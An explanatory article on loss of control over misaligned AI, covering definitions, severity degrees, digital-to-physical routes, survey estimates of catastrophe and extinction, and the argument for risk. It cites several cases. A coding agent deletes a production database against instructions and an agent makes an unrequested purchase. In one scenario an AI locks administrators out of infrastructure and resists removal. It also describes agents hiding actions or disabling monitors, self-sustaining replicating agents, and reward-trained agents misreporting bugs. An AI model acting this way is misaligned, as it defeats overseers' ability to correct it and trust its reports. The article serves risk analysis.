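# The probability of losing control over misaligned AI, and the part played by physical action

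## What is loss of control, and where does digital action become physical?

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system and have no clear way to regain that ability. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and 29 governments backed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

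Published estimates of the probability of losing control over misaligned AI range from far below 1% to above 90%. A good part of the disagreement arises because AI systems are computer programs, and it isn't obvious how a program would take control of the power stations, trucks and workers that the world depends on.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a machine interface. It makes a plan, acts, checks the result and carries on, whereas a plain chatbot stops after answering a question. An agent may create files, do things on the web or pass work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that agents do this "with little to no human oversight".

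An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen in training, without anyone programming in the wrong goal. Sometimes the goal that developers train for is a poor stand-in for the one they meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the people who graded their answers, but no better at being right. Sometimes the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. Neither experiment hurt anyone, but the same sort of error could do harm in a system with far more ability and access.

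Misalignment and loss of control are different, though people often confuse them. Uuk and colleagues point out that a misaligned system is still under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. A dishonest cashier is under control in roughly the same way if somebody counts the till every night.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This is a much more demanding standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Casper and colleagues define as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Researchers disagree about whether loss of control requires superintelligence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions from across the field and found that some assume superintelligence, while others require only what the computer scientist Stuart Russell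 calls a "sufficiently capable machine".

### What counts as losing control

The definitions also differ on whether control must be hard to regain. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues discuss a case in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Its users failed to direct it reliably, so the EU wording, read literally, covers the case. The safety report's wording doesn't, because the users easily regained control. People who agree on the facts about today's AI can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

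Even "extremely costly or impossible" covers two quite different situations. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between them as the critical distinction. It has to be critical for anyone planning an emergency response, because they can plan for recovery only if it is possible, and otherwise all the useful work must happen before control is lost.

Researchers also separate active from passive loss of control. In active loss, the AI works against oversight, for instance by disabling a monitoring program or hiding what it has done. In passive loss, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* attributes passive loss to AI decisions that are too opaque, too complex or too fast for meaningful oversight, or that people have no incentive to check. For example, a grid operator might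 let an AI balance supply and demand because the AI does it better than the staff. Fifteen years later, the staff who knew how to do it might have retired, and the grid might have grown too intricate to run by hand. The operator would have lost control without the AI ever rebelling, and the AI need not be dramatically misaligned for this to happen.

Most of the research and most of the frightening scenarios concern active loss of control. Usually these involve an AI that nobody meant to escape human control, but somebody could also build or instruct a system to do so, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of that control.

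### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for loss-of-control scenarios and found 40 that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost of the outcome. They then placed these 12 by severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and from this they derived three degrees of loss of control.

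In a deviation, the AI does something its users didn't want, but the damage is small and stopping it is easy. For example, a user told OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item without asking. Deviation covers damage up to about $1.4 billion, a threshold that the authors took from a US government assessment of national-level emergencies and adjusted for inflation. They don't think deviation should be called loss of control.

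Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually contain it. In one scenario, "CyberChain Reaction", an AI locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios involve this middle degree of loss of control.

Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. The example is human extinction, which accounts for the remaining four.

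The scheme is useful, mostly because it shows how much of the literature concerns disasters that people would survive and recover from, but it has two weaknesses. It uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so its chart cannot show an event that is mild but permanent, or severe but brief. It also excludes disempowerment as too uncertain, which leaves no clear place for a future in which everyone is alive and nobody is poor, but humans no longer decide anything important.

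### Four events that are easy to confuse

To make room for such cases, it helps to keep four events apart:

1. A contained incident: an AI system does harm and people stop it.
2. Lasting loss of control: an AI system keeps running that nobody can direct, correct or stop.
3. Disempowerment: humanity lastingly loses the ability to shape its own future.
4. Extinction: no human being is left alive.

Arguments about AI risk often slide down this list as if each event brought the next one with it. None of them does.

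The deleted database was an incident and went no further. Even CyberChain Reaction, for all its damage, ends with people back in charge.

Lasting loss of control without disempowerment is less familiar, but it may be the kind closest to happening. Casper and colleagues report credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "invasive species in cyberspace". They mention two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as signs of how independent existing agents can be, even earning cryptocurrency to cover their own running costs. If a program of this sort spread to so many rented servers that nobody could ever remove it, people would have permanently lost control of that program. That alone would not mean they had lost control of anything else.

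Stix and colleagues set aside disempowerment without extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this outcome as one in which people stay numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilization goes. It could happen without a disaster, through many decisions to delegate that are each reasonable on their own.

A prediction of "disempowerment" may describe tyranny, or a change that many people would hardly notice. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people by seizing power. Under domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get the things they want. Under disenfranchisement, they play the key role in settling humanity's future. People disenfranchised in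 this sense could still be healthy, rich and free in their daily lives. For this reason, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which draws on Bales, treats many senses of disempowerment as falling well short of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

A claim of extinction needs a separate argument because people live in scattered places, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and adapt. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. Sienicki and Sienicki also say the worst outcomes need not happen in a fixed order, so extinction could come without civilization collapsing first.

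They put the bookkeeping in a short formula. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Let E be any of three permanent endings: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or permanent disempowerment. Let Q be the conditional probability of avoiding all three given that the catastrophe has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The first part covers a disaster followed by a failure to preserve or rebuild what matters. The last term covers routes that involve no disaster, such as slow disempowerment. Anyone who only multiplies the chance of an AI catastrophe by the chance of not recovering has assumed that the routes without a disaster have zero probability.

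### From data to matter

Everything an AI system does begins as output from a computer. What differs is what sits at the other end of the wire.

Sometimes an AI agent's actions have only digital effects on another computer. For example, an agent that copies a file changes the contents of a disk.

An AI agent's digital actions can have physical effects through people, or through machines that people have already installed. If an agent orders a crate of chemicals, it only sends data to a supplier's website, and then a worker packs the crate and a driver delivers it. If it sends the command "open" to a valve in a waterworks, a motor turns the valve.

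Sometimes the AI moves things directly by controlling a robot. Unlike a valve, which does only the job its owners installed it to do, a general-purpose robot can do jobs nobody had in mind.

A physical route is any path by which a program's output changes the physical world, so the crate, the valve and the robot all involve one. The boundaries between the cases are not sharp. Deleting a hospital's dosage records is a digital act that can lead to a patient getting the wrong dose. A self-driving car counts both as existing machinery, because someone already owns it, and as a robot, because software steers it. The standard definition of an AI system, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, includes outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments" but does not define the boundary between them.

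The soft boundary between digital and physical action matters especially for the AI systems people worry about most. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defines the "powerful AI" that his and other companies are trying to build. It is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies. It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It has no body, but it can order materials, give directions to people, and operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new robots for itself.

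By that definition, an AI's lack of a body tells you little about what it can do, because it can reach the robots and the laboratory through the computer, just as it would a web page. Amodei adds that people already do many things on behalf of others they have never met. The definition doesn't settle the much harder question of whether acting through people and machines would be enough for an AI to take and keep power.

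The distinction between digital and physical action is blurry, but speed is a good reason to keep it. Such a model might act at 10 to 100 times human speed, but Amodei allows that the response time of the physical world may slow it down. Copying a file can take a second, for example, while a crate of chemicals still has to be delivered by truck.

### Losing control when no AI gains it

All of these definitions concern what the AI can do and whether anyone can stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the people instead, and proposes that they are in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things. People must be able to choose and revise their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which the paper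 calls requisite variety, a term from the study of control systems. And the different parts of an organisation must not work against each other.

Any of the four can fail without an AI gaining anything. The paper's clearest example is a court swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. If the fakes come in faster than anyone can check them, the court can no longer reliably decide cases on what really happened. It has then lost control in the sense that matters to the people before it, even though no AI runs the court. Research journals face the same problem with fake submissions. Flooding a court with documents is about as purely digital as an act can be, but it can still put the wrong person in prison.

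Control also has levels, and losing it at one level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Chin and colleagues give the *Titanic* as an example. If the iceberg had opened four compartments instead of five, the crew would have lost those four but kept the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York even if the ship sank. Similarly, a society could lose control of an AI system but keep control of its food, its courts and its government. It could also lose control of those while every AI system still had a working off switch.

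This definition is a real improvement for thinking about passive loss of control because it directs attention to the institutions that would fail, but it is much too broad for forecasting. According to the paper, loss of control in this sense has long been possible and AI is already causing small instances of it, so its probability would have to be 100%. The figures people quote for AI risk concern far narrower and far worse events, and the same number can be alarming or reassuring depending on which of those events it refers to.

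## What probabilities have been given, and for which event?

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about disasters caused by AI. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The main disaster it was asked about was the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years, which would be over 800 million people at today's population.

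According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the probability of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at physical tasks as well as cognitive ones. The 10% figure is therefore not an estimate of the risk from a brilliant AI that still needs people to do physical work.

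The figures for nearer dates are much lower. For 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

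LEAP offers two conditional probabilities, but no good way to combine them into a single number, because that requires knowing how likely each scenario is. An earlier LEAP report appeared to give a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that this isn't a probability of rapid progress, and the institute changed its wording in response to the objection.

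LEAP's catastrophe is also a different event from loss of control. It would include terrorists killing a billion people with a virus designed by an AI that did exactly as they told it, but not AI systems permanently taking over every important decision if nobody died.

In the same wave, the institute asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% probability, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters, who have a reputation as the skeptics in this debate, think AI is likely to cause serious harm but doubt that it would end humanity.

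### Other recent surveys

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

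The question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a natural plague would count too, although the respondents were surely thinking mostly of AI. The comments also show that respondents interpreted the question differently, so two people with identical expectations could have given very different numbers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around.

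MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, in which people give estimates, see the rest of the group's and then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. For 18 of the 24, they judged a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at least 10% likely if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

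This sounds far worse than LEAP's 1% by 2030, mostly because of what the MIT panel counted as "catastrophic". The term covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilization-scale harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. The experts thought practical, affordable precautions would help, but even with those in place they put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. Most of these could happen without an AI escaping anyone's control.

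The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners for its report *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Of these, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing on to maintain US leadership in AI. That group would include both someone who accepts 1% and estimates 2% and someone who accepts 40% and estimates 50%, so the result can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. It is still alarming, because it suggests that most of these people already think the race is too risky by their own standards. The recent cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models all happened after the survey closed, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, thinks they would have influenced the answers.

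### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Figures for what "AI researchers" think usually come from a survey that Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group asked about extinction in three slightly different ways and assigned the wordings at random.

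The median answer was 5% when the question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It was also 5% for a second wording, which added a limit of 100 years. For the third wording, which named human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause, the median was 10%.

The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, because failing to control AI is only one of several ways AI advances could ruin humanity. Different people answered each wording, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Psychologists have long known that people often judge a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it, and something similar may have happened here. Unfortunately, the narrower wording is the one closest to loss of control over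 misaligned AI.

AI Impacts also asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, argued with each other in teams and then forecast again. The median AI expert put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

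| Respondents | When | Event | Horizon | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030, including physical tasks | Median 10% |
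| 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 272 experts, MIT | About 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm | 2030 | Business as usual | Mean of at least 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Late 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 5% |
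| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Late 2023 | The same | 100 years | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 10% |
| AI experts in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | AI-caused extinction | 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | AI-caused extinction | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |

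AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. They still hadn't appeared in late March 2026, when DismalScientist extended the deadline of *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market on the median answer, to wait for them. The best-known numbers on what AI researchers believe therefore date from 2023, when AI agents could do very little.

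*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This opinion about policy doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, since a researcher could favor a slowdown whether they put the probability at 60% or 1%.

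### What individual researchers meant in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one of his posts, in which he said that AI's own builders sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation post drew over 110 million views and is probably the most widely read warning about AI ever written, but the claim everyone repeated from it uses the word "could" and includes no numerical probability.

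Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance of AI leading to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high".

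Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance that humanity dies out, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He usually says 10% to 20%, and in a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* he said that this was just gut feeling. Most individuals' figures are probably also guesses, although some people calculate theirs from a chain of steps. A guess of 10% may mean that the person can't rule extinction out and thinks it would be foolish to call the risk negligible. It is not a measured frequency or an upper limit on the risk.

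Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that week, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor. Axios reports that he also expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. He gave no number for either claim. His statement is the closest of the September statements to the subject of misaligned AI permanently escaping control, and he distinguished loss of control from the deaths that might follow.

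Some figures are much higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, though the statement Klainerman cites gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's overall figure could be much lower, for example if Williams expects strong regulation next year.

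Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase vague enough to cover a lasting dictatorship in which every AI obeyed its owner.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists people's probabilities of "doom" from AI, which range from less than 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gives only a name and a number for each person, but notes that people define "doom" variously as existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. MIRI's position is more specific. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques. This claim about extinction is conditional, so someone who accepted it completely but thought the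 world would ban superintelligence in time could still have a low p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

### Four meanings of 10%

The number 10% keeps turning up in this debate, and it hardly ever means the same thing twice:

- Hubinger means that every human being is dead within ten years, and he says *over* 10%.
- The LEAP experts mean that at least a tenth of humanity dies in some five-year period before 2100, in a world where AI progress has been rapid.
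- The researchers who answered the control question for AI Impacts mean that humanity dies out or permanently loses its power, at any time, because it couldn't control AI.
- The MIT experts mean that by 2030 one particular kind of AI risk does $100 billion in damage, or something about as bad.

Someone who agreed with the MIT experts might find Hubinger's forecast absurd, yet a headline saying "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would accurately describe all four estimates.

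Christiano's 2023 post *My views on "doom"* shows how much the probability depends on the event. He put 22% on humans building AI systems that take over. He put 20% on most people dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, with only about half of that coming from a takeover and the rest from things like more destructive wars. He put 46% on humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* correctly lists 46% for him, but a reader who took that for his probability of extinction, or even of losing control to a misaligned AI, would be off by a factor of two or more.

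In a 2026 discussion of the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the probability of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that literal extinction would follow a takeover about a quarter of the time. Multiplying these estimates gives roughly 9% for extinction through a takeover in that decade, so the same beliefs can yield either figure, depending on whether the event is takeover or extinction.

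Differences in the event being forecast can't explain all the disagreement, however. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts and the superforecasters answered the same question about extinction, and their median estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

### Who answers

Part of the remaining spread comes from who takes the survey. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so a survey of leaders in AI safety will find many worried people. The summit's organisers acknowledged this. A reader of their results went further, complaining that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, recommended essays from the middle of that cluster, and then reported that everyone agreed.

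A public event on AI risk at Harvard is a cleaner example, because its audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers, and that the means were 50.5% and 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, along with a small change in wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Similarly, three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gave more than 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, thinks of them as junior AI professionals of a kind common in the safety community.

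People who worry about AI are more likely to work on safety, and people who think AI will probably kill everyone are less likely to spend their careers making it more capable. A median from a safety conference therefore can't stand in for "expert opinion", and neither can a median from machine learning researchers if most of them have hardly thought about the question. This selection doesn't show that the worried people are wrong, just as volcanologists' greater worry about volcanoes doesn't discredit them.

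The AI Impacts survey was supposed to avoid this problem, but about 85% of the researchers it contacted didn't respond. A commenter on one of AI Impacts' posts about the survey suspected that unconcerned researchers hadn't opened it. Grace replies that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, with no mention of risk. She adds that about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. Even if everyone who dropped out partway had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

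Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to be activists, and their median was also 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about these effects gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

This is a good answer to the charge that activists dominated the survey. It can't show what the 85% who didn't reply believe, because researchers who find the subject silly might also ignore an email about "the future of AI progress". But for the true median to be far below 5%, non-respondents would have to differ greatly from respondents, including those respondents who had barely considered the question. Grace found that researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher risk estimates, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the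 result.

### Percentages, odds and open questions

A more worrying possibility is that many people have no stable number in mind. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds of 1 in X, and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* gives the difference as a factor of 750,000.

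If that held for AI researchers, their 5% would be nearly worthless, but AI Impacts doubts that it does. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or far more, and they can't all have meant a tiny fraction of a percent. Grace knows of only one study that found the effect, and nobody has shown that the odds version is more accurate.

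Mentioning lightning strikes in the question seems to lead people to give tiny answers, just as asking for a percentage leads them to give answers of 1% or more. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust both versions, and it would be a mistake to quote the 1 in 15 million as the true probability. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to base policy on the difference between 3% and 5%.

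Some critics object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints from researchers that the framing of the AI Impacts questions promotes the idea of an existential threat, and that the survey leans toward alarm because of its links to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents so that unconcerned people will answer too. She also points out that half the respondents answered questions about ordinary harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

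A team at University College London (UCL) avoided the framing problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says its findings are very different from the story that researchers are fixated on existential risk.

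AI Impacts criticizes the UCL survey's methods. The survey's response rate was 4%, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Even if the 3% is exactly right, it doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher who can name only one worry about AI might name something other than extinction and still give extinction a 5% probability. UCL's result does refute the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the probability they would give if asked.

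Intelligibberish gives another explanation for the lack of worry, that most researchers haven't studied the subject. It cites a survey by Severin Field in which only 21% of AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. In the same survey, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

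### Twenty-two people who tried to agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports a 2023 attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to resolve the disagreement by giving a small group of capable people a clear question and plenty of time. If the disagreement came only from confused questions and unread arguments, this should have settled most of it.

The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 skeptics, mainly superforecasters. Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which civilization doesn't recover. They then spent dozens of hours reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds about 2100.

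The concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved much toward the other. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding.

One of the best cruxes they found was whether, before 2030, an organization that tests AI systems would conclude that one could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, given how likely they thought each answer was. So a forecaster's good record on next year's AI progress may be little evidence of which side is right. The forecasters in Epoch AI's study were mostly accurate about benchmarks of AI research ability in 2025, but a skeptic could have made the same predictions.

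The groups were closer on two other questions than in their headline forecasts. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted major population declines and very low well-being as well as extinction, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. The groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

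Much of the gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore comes from a disagreement about how fast the world will change. The skeptics expect change to remain slow, as it usually has been, leaving people plenty of time to notice problems and respond. The concerned group thinks machines more capable than humans would break this pattern.

They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing all humans would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. Some skeptics argued that an AI would need strong physical capabilities, not just cognitive ability, to do this sort of damage. They also expected that a long tail of jobs would still need people, however intelligent the software became.

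## Why might a misaligned AI become uncontrollable?

The forecasters who spent dozens of hours arguing with each other still disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and about whether anyone could stop the ones that did. The argument for worrying about both has four premises:

1. Developers will build highly capable agents that pursue goals over long stretches of time.
2. Training can leave such an agent with goals that nobody intended and that testing doesn't reveal.
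3. Most goals give an agent a reason to gain resources and resist correction.
4. Such agents could outmatch human efforts to correct them.

All four premises have to be true of the same system, so anyone who rejects one can reject the conclusion, and critics mostly differ in which one they attack. None of the premises requires the AI to be conscious or to dislike people. The list doesn't include probabilities, although the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has estimated them for a similar chain of premises. The argument is about active loss of control, and people could still passively hand over their decisions if the last three premises were false.

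### Agents with goals

Few people now dispute that developers will build capable agents, since they already do and customers pay for the results. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a further reason to expect these agents to be goal-directed. Any long task in the real world runs into obstacles, and to finish it a system must notice each one, find a way around it and carry on toward the same result. This is all MIRI means by goal-oriented behavior. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has no feelings about chess, but it changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it and keeps playing to win.

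Amodei thinks arguments of this kind tacitly assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with no regard for anything else. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that a language model picks up a vast range of humanlike characters and motivations from the text it learns from, and that later training seems mostly to select among them. Later training can also teach the model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. On this view, a very capable agent might behave more like a conscientious employee than like a chess program that pursues only a win.

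But a conscientious employee still has goals, and Amodei agrees that models stay coherent for longer as they get better at long tasks. So a weaker version of MIRI's premise still holds, and it allows for an agent that cares how it reaches its goal.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor instead doubts the "highly capable" part, arguing on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that current systems aren't technically on track to reach general intelligence. This objection has since become less convincing. By early 2026, some of the strongest engineers Amodei had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI, and models had begun to make progress on unsolved problems in mathematics.

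### Goals that nobody intended

Developers train an AI rather than writing its goals into it directly. They choose a training method and data, and the method adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well. Because the scoring measures only behavior, training keeps any internal tendency that produces good behavior in the training cases, even if it would produce bad behavior elsewhere. MIRI divides the possible failures into those of outer alignment, which means choosing the right target, and those of inner alignment, which means getting any chosen target into the system at all. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem.

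Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever a reviewer approves its work. The agent usually wins approval by writing code that works. But sometimes the reviewer misses a bug, and then a favorable report that omits the bug gets the same reward as fixing it would have. Each such reward nudges the agent toward playing down problems. After enough of them, the agent is partly aiming to make its work look finished, a goal the developer didn't intend.

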